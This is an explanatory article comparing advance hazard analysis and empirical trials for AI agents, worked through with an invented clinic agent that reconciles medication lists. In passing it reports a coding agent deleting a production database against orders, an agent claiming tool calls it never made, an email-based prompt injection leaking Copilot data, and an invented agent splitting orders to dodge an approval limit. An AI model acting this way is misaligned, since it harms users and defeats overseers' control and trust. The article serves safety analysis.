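# Agentic AI failures found by advance hazard analysis and by empirical trials

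## Two ways to learn how an agent can fail

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that change things outside the model. A program that looks up a patient, compares prescriptions and writes a new order is an agent, but a chatbot that answers a question about a medicine is not. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that agents differ from older automation because they decide what to do as they go instead of following a set plan. They can therefore cope with more variety, but are harder for people to predict.

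The people responsible for an agent have two ways to learn how it might fail. They can study the task and the system before anything runs and list what could go wrong, or they can run the agent, in a test or in real work, and watch what does go wrong. Which failures could careful analysis list beforehand, and which appear only when the agent runs?

Advance analysis can usually foresee only part of a failure, as one well-known case shows. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes the event among 487 public records about agents. An analyst who knew that the agent could run commands on that database could have listed the deletion of production data as a hazard beforehand. It would have been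 much harder to work out on paper that the agent would delete the data against explicit orders, or how often.

### Losses, hazards and risk

A loss is an outcome that the people responsible regard as unacceptable, such as an injury or destroyed data. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. Both definitions follow the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a control problem. In its example of a nuclear power plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and on how close the nearest city is, and the engineers may be unable to control either. The handbook also requires that a hazard be a state worth preventing. Flight doesn't count as a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight might crash, because aircraft are meant to fly.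 Similarly, "can write to the database" shouldn't be listed as a hazard for an agent whose job is to write to the database.

Other safety documents use "hazard" more loosely. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which two international standards bodies issued for people who draft standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". By that definition, a bottle of the blood thinner warfarin is a hazard while it sits on the shelf, whereas by Leveson and Thomas's definition the hazard is the state in which a patient's current orders contain the wrong dose. Their definition suits agents better because a designer can try to detect and block a state.

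A failure class is a group of failures with the same mechanism, such as false reports of completed work. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) is an evaluation that compares what agents claim with the trace of what they did. It describes an agent that, on 8 of 50 turns, claimed tool calls it had not made. A user who read only the agent's answers would have believed the work was done.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The ISO/IEC guide divides the probability into exposure to the hazardous situation, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For an agent, exposure means how often people use it or how often a given situation arises, and it is the denominator of any failure rate. Ten wrong orders would be unacceptable among a hundred patients, but among a million they may be fewer than the staff made before the agent was introduced.

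Residual risk is the risk that remains once all safeguards are in place. It includes known problems that nobody could fully fix. The risk-management vocabulary ISO Guide 73, which BCM Institute's *Residual Risk* reproduces, notes that residual risk can also contain unidentified risk. The ISO/IEC guide similarly warns that "safe" covers only recognised hazards. An estimate of residual risk therefore has to include some allowance for failures that nobody has identified.

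### What each kind of evidence starts from

Advance hazard analysis starts from a description of the steps of the task, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and software around it. Analysts go through the description in a fixed order and ask how each part could go wrong. They list possible failures with their causes and consequences, and often rate how likely and serious each one is. Since nothing has to run, a team can do this while the design is still easy to change. But the list can be no better than the description. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) explains why software makes this problem worse. When a computer does something unsafe, it is usually working as its developers intended rather than breaking as a valve does, and people often recognise the danger only in retrospect.

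A controlled trial starts with a working agent, a set of tasks, a test environment and a rule for judging the result. Testers may also add an attacker. The trial records what the agent did, and because testers know how many times they ran it, they can also calculate a failure rate. That rate applies to the agent and conditions they tested. Reid and colleagues note that rewording the prompt or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent. They suggest multiplying a failure rate from simulation by a safety factor before using it to predict failures in real use, with a larger factor when the simulation is less realistic. Some problems may not appear in a test environment at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of agents that rely on outdated information.

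An incident record describes a single event that somebody noticed outside a planned test, under real conditions that no tester had to imagine. Such records seldom include a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong, so Kumar and colleagues warn readers not to compute failure rates from their registry. They also separate realised harm, such as the Replit deletion, from demonstrated capability. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. This counts as demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

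An organisation that buys an agent often starts with little of this evidence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that the makers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results and found no information on third-party testing for 23. A buyer without this evidence must do much of the analysis and testing itself.

### Where analysis and experience overlap

In practice, these sources inform each other. People who list hazards remember past incidents, and much of what they seem to foresee comes from those memories. Some hospitals have made the link formal. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) describes an incident-reporting system connected to a list of 23 radiotherapy failures that experts at a German university clinic had predicted. Staff who reported an incident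 picked the matching failure from the list or opened a new issue. Over about 15 months they filed 304 reports, which the safety officers used to add 16 failures to the list.

Hazard analysis can also inform trials. Leveson and Thomas recommend that engineers use the scenarios from a hazard analysis to define test cases, and Kumar and colleagues use incident records as seeds for new tests. Testing and real use can overlap in a pilot, which is part trial and part ordinary work. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to move from simulation to an isolated test environment, then to a small pilot with extra supervision, and only then to full use with monitoring, so that exposure to harm rises gradually.

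This mixing is good safety practice, but it makes the methods hard to compare. If testers look only for the failures on a list, their results will make the list look more complete than it is. If analysts have already read about the Replit case, they earn little credit for predicting that a coding agent might delete a database. Stanton and Baber, in *Error by design*, criticize a similar circularity in research on product usability, where a claim to have found 80% of the problems often means 80% of those the same technique had identified. A fair comparison requires analysts to finish their list before the evidence comes in, and someone to gather that evidence without consulting the list.

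### Existence, mechanism and frequency

A method can be right about one aspect of a failure and wrong about another, so it helps to separate claims about whether a class of failure exists, what mechanism produces it, and how often it occurs.

It is easiest to show that a weakness exists, because one clear case proves it, whereas showing that an agent is robust takes extensive evidence. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) used this logic. Twenty AI researchers interacted with a group of agents in a live laboratory for two weeks, looking for ways to make them fail. The study can therefore support firm claims that certain failures are possible, but almost none about how common they are.

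The mechanism of a failure matters because safeguards act on specific mechanisms. Suppose an agent reports that it sent a message, but the message never arrived. The agent may never have called the messaging tool, or the tool may have failed without returning an error. The recipient can't distinguish these cases, and an automatic check that a tool call took place would catch only the first. Analysts can propose both mechanisms, and a trace can usually show which one occurred. Public incident records often lack the detail needed to do this. In 390 of the 487 records that Kumar and colleagues collected, the sources don't indicate whether a safeguard held.

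Frequency is the hardest of the three because it requires large enough counts of both failures and exposure. The Erlangen radiotherapy team of Kornek and colleagues tested its experts' frequency ratings against incoming reports. One failure, leaving out or mislabelling an organ that the radiation should spare, was reported 68 times, and after ten months the team could raise its rating from "several times a year" to at least "once a month". For every other failure, there were too few reports to show whether the experts had set the rating too low. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) studied a hospital's use of two antibiotics and found that the analysts had listed the types of 13 of 22 reported incidents, but their frequency scores bore little relationship to how often staff reported each type.

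Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction. They define a failure mode as a mechanism by which a system can fail, and it becomes a risk only when someone assigns it a probability and a severity. A list of failure modes, however long, is therefore an incomplete risk assessment.

### When a prediction fails to come true

Researchers score an advance analysis using four terms from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer tells a signal from noise. A hit is a predicted failure that occurs, and a miss is an unpredicted failure that occurs. A false alarm is a predicted failure that does not occur, and a correct rejection is a failure that analysts did not predict and that does not occur.

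Stanton and Baber applied the scheme to a chocolate vending machine. They asked students to predict the errors buyers would make, then compared the predictions with 75 purchases they observed without the buyers' knowledge. The buyers made nine types of error, and any other type a student predicted counted as a false alarm. The researchers justify the sample size by citing an earlier study of ticket machines on the London Underground, in which 90% of the error types appeared within the first 20 transactions and no new type appeared after 75.

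That is a reasonable stopping point for a machine with a few buttons and a task that takes half a minute, but a poor one for finding rare failures. An error with a 1% chance per purchase has a 47% chance of never appearing in 75 independent purchases, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance has about a 93% chance of never appearing. Missing these errors matters little when the purchase is a chocolate bar, but when an agent drafts prescriptions, the rare failures may be the fatal ones.

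A predicted failure may also go unseen for reasons other than rarity. In the radiotherapy study, staff reported 11 of the 23 predicted failures. Kornek and colleagues consider three explanations for the other 12. A failure may be too rare to appear in 15 months, which they think probable for eight of them. The safeguard against it may be working, or the failure may have happened without anyone reporting it. They could not tell these last two apart with their data. The distinction matters because a team that deletes a hazard from its list on the grounds that "it never happens" may then remove the check that prevents it.

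Another possibility in trials of agents is that the agent never reached the situation in question. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested agents in environments with one of four kinds of trouble, such as instructions planted by an attacker, and then in environments that combined them. More capable agents ran into more of the trouble because they got further with their tasks. A weak agent can look safe because it gave up before reaching the trouble. In the combined runs, 18.9% of the failure modes had not appeared in any of the corresponding single-trouble runs. A tester who tried each kind of trouble separately would have missed these failures, and would have concluded that any predictions of them were wrong.

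Most such predictions should therefore be labelled "not yet observed". A prediction counts as a false alarm only if the agent has met the relevant situation many times under monitoring that would have caught the failure, or if someone can show that the system makes the failure impossible. Even then, the label applies only to that version of the agent. Counts of correct rejections are even less reliable. Stanton and Baber calculated theirs by subtracting hits, misses and false alarms from a theoretical maximum, which is feasible for a vending machine. Any such count for an agent would be arbitrary, because nobody has a complete list of the things an agent could do wrong.

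Hits and misses are firmer because they depend on actual events. A hazard left off a list becomes a miss only when it causes trouble. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two hazard workshops for a London service that monitors patients on warfarin. The groups listed 61 and 72 risks, but neither mentioned that the electronic record might disagree with the paper record that the patient carries.

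### The clinic agent

Disagreement between records is the daily work of the agent in the following example, which is invented. A clinic sees patients who have recently left hospital. For each of them there are three lists of medicines: the clinic's own electronic record, the hospital's discharge list, and a list that the patient keeps at home and that the receptionist scans. The lists often differ, and someone has to decide what the patient should now be taking. The clinic gives the first pass to an agent, which works through these steps:

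1. It opens the patient's file and reads the three lists.
2. It matches entries that refer to the same medicine, including brand names and generic names.
3. It notes every difference in medicine, dose or timing.
4. It resolves each difference with the help of the clinical notes and a drug reference, or marks it as a question for the clinician.
5. It drafts orders to continue, change, start or stop each medicine, and writes a short summary of its reasons.

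A clinician then reads the summary and the draft orders, and approves, edits or rejects each order. Approved orders go to the pharmacy.

The agent has tools to read the three lists and the clinical notes, search the drug reference, and write draft orders and the summary into the patient's file. It has no tool that sends anything to the pharmacy, so the clinician must approve every order. Before the clinician sees a draft, the ordering software checks it against the patient's recorded allergies, known drug interactions and dose limits. The system also logs every tool call, and staff can compare the log with the agent's summary.

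## Task analysis and failure-mode worksheets

In one family of advance hazard analysis methods, analysts go through the steps of a task or the parts of a system one at a time and ask the same questions about each. They write the answers in a worksheet, with a row for every failure they think possible.

### Breaking the job into steps

Analysts usually begin with hierarchical task analysis, in which they split a goal into smaller goals until each one is a simple operation. The clinic agent's goal is a correct, current set of draft orders for one patient. One step, reading the three lists, splits into opening the right file and reading the clinic's record, the hospital's discharge list and the scan of the patient's own list. Each group of steps also has a plan, a rule about order and repetition. Here the plan might be to do steps 1 to 3 in order, repeat step 4 for every difference, and then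 do step 5. Analysts stop splitting when more detail would reveal no new way for the task to go wrong.

The steps should be the ones people really follow, which can differ from the written procedure. Ashour, Phipps and Ashcroft (2022) based the task analysis in *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies* on focus groups and observation of staff at work. *AI Agents and Human Performance*, an article by the safety consultancy Human Reliability, describes how intensive care nurses sometimes gave an urgent, low-risk medicine without a prescription when no doctor was available. This was against hospital rules, and the nurses were uncomfortable telling management about it. The consultancy's researchers would have missed the practice if they had read only the rules. An AI system designed around those rules might have blocked it, forcing nurses to delay treatment or find a way round the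 software.

The clinic may have similar habits. Suppose the receptionist phones the patient's pharmacy whenever a home list is illegible. The call isn't in any written procedure, so an analyst working from documents wouldn't think to ask what happens when the agent receives the illegible scan and nobody phones.

Human Reliability also recommends writing down whether a person or the AI system does each step. The clinician's approval then becomes a step with its own possible failures, such as approving a draft without reading it.

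### SHERPA

In SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, analysts classify each step of a task as an action, a check, a retrieval of information, a communication or a selection between options. They then apply a short, fixed list of error types for that kind of step. An action can come too early or too late, go on too long, stay incomplete, affect the wrong object or never happen. A retrieval can produce no information, wrong information or only part of it. For each error that seems credible, the analysts note its consequence, any later step at which someone could recover from it, its rough likelihood and a remedy.

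*Applying hierarchical task analysis to medication administration errors* (Lane, Stanton and Harrison, 2006) uses this approach to study how hospital staff give medicines. The approach carries over to agents fairly easily because its error types describe what visibly goes wrong without explaining why. For example, an omitted check looks the same in a log whether a nurse or an agent omitted it.

The following rows cover steps 1 and 4 of the clinic agent's job.

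| Step | Error type | What could happen | Who or what could catch it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the lists | Information not obtained | The home list fails to load and the agent carries on with two lists | Clinician, if the summary names its sources | Block drafts until the log shows all three reads |
| 1. Read the lists | Incomplete information | The agent reads one page of a two-page discharge list | Clinician, by opening the original | Compare page counts |
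| 1. Read the lists | Right operation, wrong object | The agent opens the file of another patient with the same name | Clinician, by checking the birth date | Match name, birth date and record number |
| 4. Resolve differences | Check omitted | The agent accepts the hospital's dose without opening the notes | Comparison of the log with the summary | Require a notes lookup for every change |
| 4. Resolve differences | Wrong selection | The agent restarts a medicine that the hospital stopped because of bleeding | Clinician | Send every restart to the clinician as a question |
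| 4. Resolve differences | Information not communicated | The agent settles a difference that it should have marked as a question | Clinician, by comparing the lists | Show settled differences as well as open ones |

The error in the wrong-patient row has already occurred in tests. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a review of medical uses, describes clinical agents that coded patients' visits accurately and then wrote them into the wrong records. When the testers changed a single digit of a patient's record number, the agents missed it in nearly all cases. At the clinic, this error would also weaken the allergy check, because the ordering software uses the allergies listed in the file where it finds the draft, and that file would belong to the wrong patient.

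Analysts can shorten the list of error types for a particular field. In *Predicting design-induced error in the cockpit*, Stanton, Harris and colleagues (2010) used 12 for flight-deck tasks, including repeating a task, doing too much or too little, and misreading information. Under their rating rule, a step fails if an error is both likely and serious.

### HAZOP

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to find how a plant might depart from its intended operation. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review of methods for instrumentation and control systems in nuclear plants, describes how a guide word and a parameter combine to form a deviation. For example, "more" and "flow" make "increased flow". A team from several disciplines then identifies each deviation's possible causes and consequences and judges whether the existing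 safeguards are adequate.

For the clinic agent, the parameters might be the dose, the identity of a medicine and the age of a list. Applying "more" to the dose gives an overdose in a draft order. Applying "late" to the list gives a case where the hospital might send a corrected discharge list after the agent has read the old one. Applying "other than" to the identity gives a case where the agent might match two medicines with similar names but different effects. The corrected discharge list is a useful find because the agent could do everything right with the information it had and still produce a dangerous order.

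Most software has no direct counterpart to pipes and pressures, so the software version Teikari describes uses longer phrases. A function might start when its trigger conditions aren't met, stop before it has finished, or run in the wrong operating mode. The last phrase fairly describes the Replit deletion during a code freeze, although the right phrase is easy to find in hindsight.

The amount of work grows quickly. Engineers on a Korean reactor protection system applied a 20-question checklist to each of 19 software modules, which makes 380 questions about a single hazard, the failure to shut the reactor down when necessary. Some findings were modest. For example, one module handled an impossible sensor reading properly, but only after it had finished all its other logic, so the team suggested moving that check to the front.

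*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adapts the method for people who must decide whether an advanced AI system is safe enough. Its guide words are "No", "Partial", "Wrong Level", "Deferred", "Assumed" and "As-If". The decision-maker gets 90 minutes, without automated help, to apply these words to the system and find objections that nobody has yet recorded. At the clinic, someone using "Assumed" might ask whether clinicians really open the original lists before they approve an order.

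### FMEA and the risk priority number

HAZOP produces descriptions. Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, adds scores, which is why Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, call it semi-quantitative. Analysts list what each part or step should do, the ways it could fail to do it, and the causes and effects of each failure. They then score the severity of the effect, how often the failure is likely to occur, and how hard it would be to detect. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods and Their Integration* (2025) gives the usual next step, which is to multiply the scores into a risk priority number:

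risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability

Scores often run from 1 to 10. Confusingly, a high detectability score means that people are unlikely to detect the failure. The table shows three ways step 5, drafting the orders and the summary, could fail, with invented scores.

| Failure in step 5 | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
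| The agent drafts a weekly dose of methotrexate as a daily dose | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| The agent leaves out a medicine that the patient should continue | 7 | 4 | 5 | 140 |
| The summary gives a reason that the notes don't support | 4 | 6 | 7 | 168 |

People with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. An order for daily doses gets a low detectability score because the ordering software would probably flag it. If the team worked down the list by risk priority number, it would start with badly supported explanations and leave the potentially fatal order until last.

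This happens because the risk priority number multiplies severity scores, which are ordinal. They rank outcomes without measuring the distance between them, so a 10 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily two and a half times as bad. The team could just as well score a fatal outcome as 30, because the order of outcomes would stay the same. The methotrexate error would then have a risk priority number of 180 and move from the bottom of the list to the top, even though nothing about the agent or the patients had changed.

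Attaching percentages to the scores doesn't solve the problem. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns radiotherapy, reproduces a widely used scale in which an occurrence score of 1 stands for a frequency of 0.01% and a score of 2 for 0.02%. For detectability, a score of 1 means a 0.01% chance that the failure goes undetected, and a score of 2 means a 0.2% chance. Raising either score from 1 to 2 therefore doubles the risk priority number, but the underlying probability doubles for occurrence and increases 20-fold for detectability.

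Two failures of equal severity can have the same risk priority number even though one reaches patients ten times as often as the other. A failure that scores 2 for occurrence and 1 for detectability should happen and go undetected in about 2 of every 100 million cases. One that scores 1 for occurrence and 2 for detectability should do so in about 2 of every 10 million. Ties between unlike failures are common because the 1,000 possible combinations of the three scores give only 120 different products.

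A team can avoid much of this trouble by keeping the three scores separate, reviewing every high-severity failure even when the product of its scores is low, and defining the scores more carefully. *The ML FMEA in Action*, which applies the method to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, introduces criteria for severity, occurrence and detection tailored to machine learning. Better definitions would help two analysts give the same score, but before the clinic's new agent has run, they would still be guessing how often it will misread a weekly dose.

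### Published analyses of AI agents

The Gradient Institute, the Australian research organisation behind the work of Reid and colleagues, adapted this kind of analysis to groups of agents that one organisation controls. The analyst breaks the whole job down to see which agents depend on which, then lists the abilities that each role needs, the errors that would matter most and the roles that have no backup. The institute illustrates six failure modes with invented cases:

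- **Cascading reliability failures.** A forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units", and other agents then order the materials, overtime and trucks for ten times the real demand.
- **Communication failures.** An agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. Another agent tells the public that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout.
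- **Monoculture collapse.** Five fraud-detection agents built on the same model all miss the same new kind of fraud.
- **Conformity bias.** A panel of agents goes along with an early, one-sided marketing proposal instead of challenging it.
- **Deficient theory of mind.** One agent orders extra stock to meet a surge in demand while another raises the price so far that the demand disappears.
- **Mixed motives.** An agent that must keep shelves full splits its purchases into orders of $9,999 to stay under an approval limit set by an agent that must save cash.

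Only the first of these applies to the clinic's agent, which works alone. If the clinic added a second agent to check the drafts, the clinic would have to consider the rest, and a checker built on the same model might well miss the same problems as the first agent.

Reid and colleagues analyse how likely these failures are but leave out their severity, which they say depends too much on the organisation. Their analysis is not a full FMEA and yields no risk priority numbers. It also includes failures outside SHERPA's list of errors. Conformity bias, for instance, is hard to find by checking one step at a time, because each agent's agreement may look reasonable on its own. The institute supports most of its six failure modes with earlier research on how language models behave, so an analyst with only a task description and a checklist could easily have missed several of them.

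One scored worksheet from health care covers AI-written text rather than an agent. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) had eight experts list 14 ways an AI-written hospital discharge summary could fail, with five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. Reviewers then tried the worksheet on 36 summaries that a language model had written from the real records of four patients in Geneva. The clinic could use a similar worksheet for the agent's summaries, but it would need other rows for the orders.

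In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) made unusual use of FMEA by applying it to warnings from a financial auditing agent while it ran, to decide which ones a person should look at. They replaced detectability with the breadth and duration of a failure's effects, which makes sense when a monitor has already detected the failure. Simple rules based on severity sent 243 warnings to people and left 10,210 less serious ones to automatic tracking.

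Bryan and Severi (2025) report in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* that Microsoft also used an FMEA to produce its list of agent failures. The practice seems less settled in laboratories. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that orders chemical measurements and ranks reaction conditions within limits that people have approved. The paper mentions a hazard assessment before that approval only as a possible future addition.

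### When the agent chooses its own steps

Anyone who fills in a worksheet of this kind assumes that the steps are known beforehand, that each step has a clear correct form, and that failures arise one at a time. All three assumptions are questionable for an agent.

The clinic agent's five steps describe its job, but they don't determine what it will do on a given day. It might draft an order, notice a gap, return to the notes and start again. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents from workflows, in which a program calls a language model at set points along a fixed path. A worksheet suits a workflow much better than an agent. *ARGOS* (2026), which deals with robots that follow spoken or written instructions, goes further. It argues that hazard analysis fails if it starts from a fixed list of functions such as "navigate" or "lift", because each new instruction can create behaviour that isn't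 on the list.

That conclusion is too strong for an agent with few tools. The clinic agent can make only five kinds of tool call: read a list, read the notes, search the drug reference, write orders and write the summary. A run of ten calls could follow nearly ten million different sequences, but the analyst can still ask how each kind of call might go wrong. *Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge* (Demirhan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers AI systems that used tools to answer medical questions. The systems left out information that the tool required in 342,515 cases, which made up more than 99% of the failures. An analyst would list "required information omitted" among the first things that could go wrong with a tool call, whatever the order of the steps.

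Such a worksheet is weaker on failures that come from doing steps in the wrong sequence. The agent might draft the orders, read the patient's home list afterwards and never revise the draft. Every call would succeed, and no row about a single call would describe the problem. A designer can prevent this by making the software refuse a draft until the agent has read all three lists. Each such rule makes the worksheet more complete but also removes some of the freedom that made an agent attractive.

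It is easy to specify how to read a list correctly, but hard to specify how to resolve a difference. If a hospital stopped a blood pressure tablet without explaining why in the notes, and the patient is still taking it at home, two good clinicians might disagree about what to do next. Boston and colleagues note the same difficulty in auditing, where the correctness of a result is often a matter of professional judgment. Even people working from an agreed list of failures don't always identify the same ones. In the Geneva study by Bednarczyk and colleagues, reviewers agreed only moderately to substantially on which failures a summary contained, even after a second round had improved their agreement.

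The clinic can still use the worksheet for much of this step, because it can clearly establish whether the agent opened the notes, named its source and marked the difference as a question. To assess the medical decision, the clinicians would first have to write down which ways of resolving the difference they would accept. For some patients, they may conclude that the agent should always ask.

The assumption that failures occur one at a time causes the most trouble at the clinic. If the agent treats two different medicines as the same one in step 2, step 3 finds no difference between the lists, step 4 has nothing to resolve, and step 5 produces a tidy order with no warning in the summary. A careful analyst could trace this chain in the "effects" column of an FMEA. The detectability score is harder to get right, because the clinician relies mainly on the summary to spot the mistake, and the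 agent based the summary on that same mistake. A team that counts the summary and the clinician as two separate checks will overestimate the chance of catching the mistake.

Two unrelated failures can also combine, which a worksheet with one failure per row can't show. Fault tree analysis can represent these combinations. It starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes, joining them with "and" and "or". In Teikari's example, either of two pumps can fill a water tank and each pump can fail in four ways, so 16 pairs of failures would stop the supply. The analyst still has to think of each cause.

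One failure can hide another. Boston and colleagues planted errors in some of the 120 sets of documents they gave to their auditing agent. The agent was an early version with known faults in how its parts worked together. Over 220 runs, their monitors could not tell the sets with planted errors from the clean ones, because those faults masked the signal. A worksheet might have listed both kinds of failure correctly and still rated the planted errors as much easier to detect than they were.

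### What the worksheets are good for

The worksheets are still worth doing, since they need no running system and little beyond the analysts' time, though Teikari estimates that a typical HAZOP takes several weeks. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, call FMEA time-consuming and heavily dependent on expert experience, which is why they asked four language models to suggest further failures of a radiotherapy planning tool. The clinic agent has five steps and a handful of tools, so a first pass should be much quicker.

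The methods are strongest on omissions and timing errors, which people easily overlook when they read a design that seems to make sense. Most people who read that the clinic agent checks three lists will picture it doing so. With the checklist, somebody has to ask what happens if it reads only two, or reads one before the hospital has finished it. The clinic can address the missing list by adding a single rule to the software before the agent receives any patient files.

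The worksheet rows also last longer than test results do. When the clinic moves its agent to a new model, it needs to recheck the occurrence scores. But the new model can still miss the home list or open the wrong patient's file, so those rows and their safeguards should stay.

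## Hazard analysis of control structures and everyday variation

Accidents can happen even when every part of a system does its job. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which used engines to slow its descent. Its software had to shut down the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software requirements. The software treated one of these signals as a landing and cut the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up.

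An FMEA of the lander might have listed a broken sensor or a jammed leg, but neither caused the accident. STPA and FRAM suit accidents of this kind better. Analysts use STPA to look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, and FRAM to look for ordinary variations in people's work that could combine to cause harm.

### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a loss of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands that keep a process within safe limits. It uses feedback from the process to maintain a process model, which is its picture of the current state. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) explains that the lander crashed because the computer received a touchdown signal, so its process model had the spacecraft on the ground, and it gave a command that would have been correct if the spacecraft had landed.

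The analysis has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then turn each hazard around to get a constraint, a condition that the system must maintain.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
3. They go through every command and look for unsafe control actions. A command can lead to a hazard if it is missing, if the controller gives it in the wrong situation, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long.
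4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might not work.

An AI agent can appear twice in the control structure, as a controller and as a process that people control (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). The clinic agent controls what goes into the draft orders, while the clinician controls the agent. Barrett and colleagues developed prompts to help analysts find AI-specific causes of trouble in a simple control loop. They leave harder cases, such as groups of agents and systems that modify their own training, for later.

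An agent's process model also depends on how people describe its tools. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) imagine a tool labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. More training wouldn't help an agent that knew nothing about the tool except its label. They argue that designers should treat agents' errors as unavoidable but manageable, much as safety engineers treat human errors, and put more effort into the system around the agent.

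### One unsafe action at the clinic

One loss at the clinic would be an injury to a patient who goes without a necessary medicine. The corresponding hazard is a set of current orders that omits that medicine. In the control structure, orders pass from the agent through the clinician to the pharmacy. The agent gets its feedback from the three lists and the notes, and the clinician gets most of theirs from the agent's summary. Drawing this structure is enough to show that no feedback comes from the patient. If a patient goes home without the right tablets, the clinic may not find out unless they call.

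The agent can draft an order to stop or pause a medicine. The table shows how each type of unsafe control action could apply to this command.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Missing | The agent doesn't draft a stop order for a blood thinner that the hospital stopped after a bleed |
| Given in the wrong situation | The agent drafts a stop order for a medicine that the patient still needs |
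| Wrong time or order | The agent drafts a stop order before it has read the patient's home list |
| Too short or too long | The agent pauses a cholesterol medicine during a course of antibiotics, and the pause continues after the course ends |

In the second row, a patient with epilepsy brought her own tablets to hospital, so the ward never prescribed them. The ward's discharge list covers only the drugs it prescribed. The agent finds the tablets in the clinic's record but not on the newer discharge list, concludes that the hospital stopped them, and drafts a stop order. Stopping these tablets suddenly can cause seizures. As with the lander, no component has failed. The discharge list is accurate for its purpose, and "trust the newest list" is usually a sensible rule.

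That is one loss scenario, and a systematic search would turn up others. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used a version of step 4 that sorts scenarios into four groups. For the epilepsy tablets, they might be:

- The agent has the right information but decides wrongly. The notes say to continue the tablets, and the agent gives priority to the newest list anyway.
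- The information is missing, late or misleading. The discharge list doesn't distinguish "stopped" from "not mentioned".
- The agent decides correctly, but the command doesn't get through. It drafts an order to continue the tablets, and the ordering software rejects the order because of an outdated product code.
- The command gets through but doesn't have the intended effect. The pharmacy supplies the tablets, but the patient has read the hospital's list and stopped taking them.

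A test that graded only the agent's drafts would miss the last two.

The clinic can now write a safety requirement: the agent must not draft a stop order unless a list or note records a decision to stop the medicine, and if a medicine is merely absent from a list, the agent must mark it as a question. Testers can check this by giving the agent files in which one list omits a medicine. The ordering software can enforce part of it by refusing any stop order that doesn't link to such a record. The software can't determine whether the linked note supports the order, so it should show the clinician the relevant sentence.

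Prevention may fail, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote three constraints for each hazard. The first keeps the system out of the hazardous state, the second detects that state and gets the system out of it, and the third deals with the damage. In the clinic, the second constraint might be a daily check of approved stop orders against the notes. The third might require staff to phone the patient, restore the medicine and review other stop orders that the agent drafted for the same reason.

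A careful analyst using a SHERPA worksheet could also have identified "stops the wrong medicine". STPA adds a search for what the agent took to be true and why, which reveals the ambiguity in the discharge list. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, including FMEA and HAZOP, STPA found all the same causes of accidents and many more, at lower cost. However, Leveson developed the method, and a longer list of scenarios doesn't necessarily predict real accidents better. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) more cautiously recommends that AI companies without a structured method try STPA on a single threat, with one or two people and a few weeks of training, to find out what resources it requires and what it adds.

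### FRAM

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, starts from how people normally work. They rush when they are busy, take shortcuts that usually work and fill gaps in their instructions. Most of this variation is harmless, and some of it keeps the work going. But occasionally several variations coincide and reinforce each other, which is the "resonance" in the name.

Analysts describe the work as a set of functions, meaning activities such as scanning a list or approving an order. *Navigating complexity of the medication management system within the home setting* (2024), a FRAM study of people with dementia and their carers, gives the six aspects that can describe a function. For the clinician's approval of draft orders, they might be:

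| Aspect | Approving the draft orders |
|---|---|
| Input | The agent's drafts and summary |
| Output | Approved orders |
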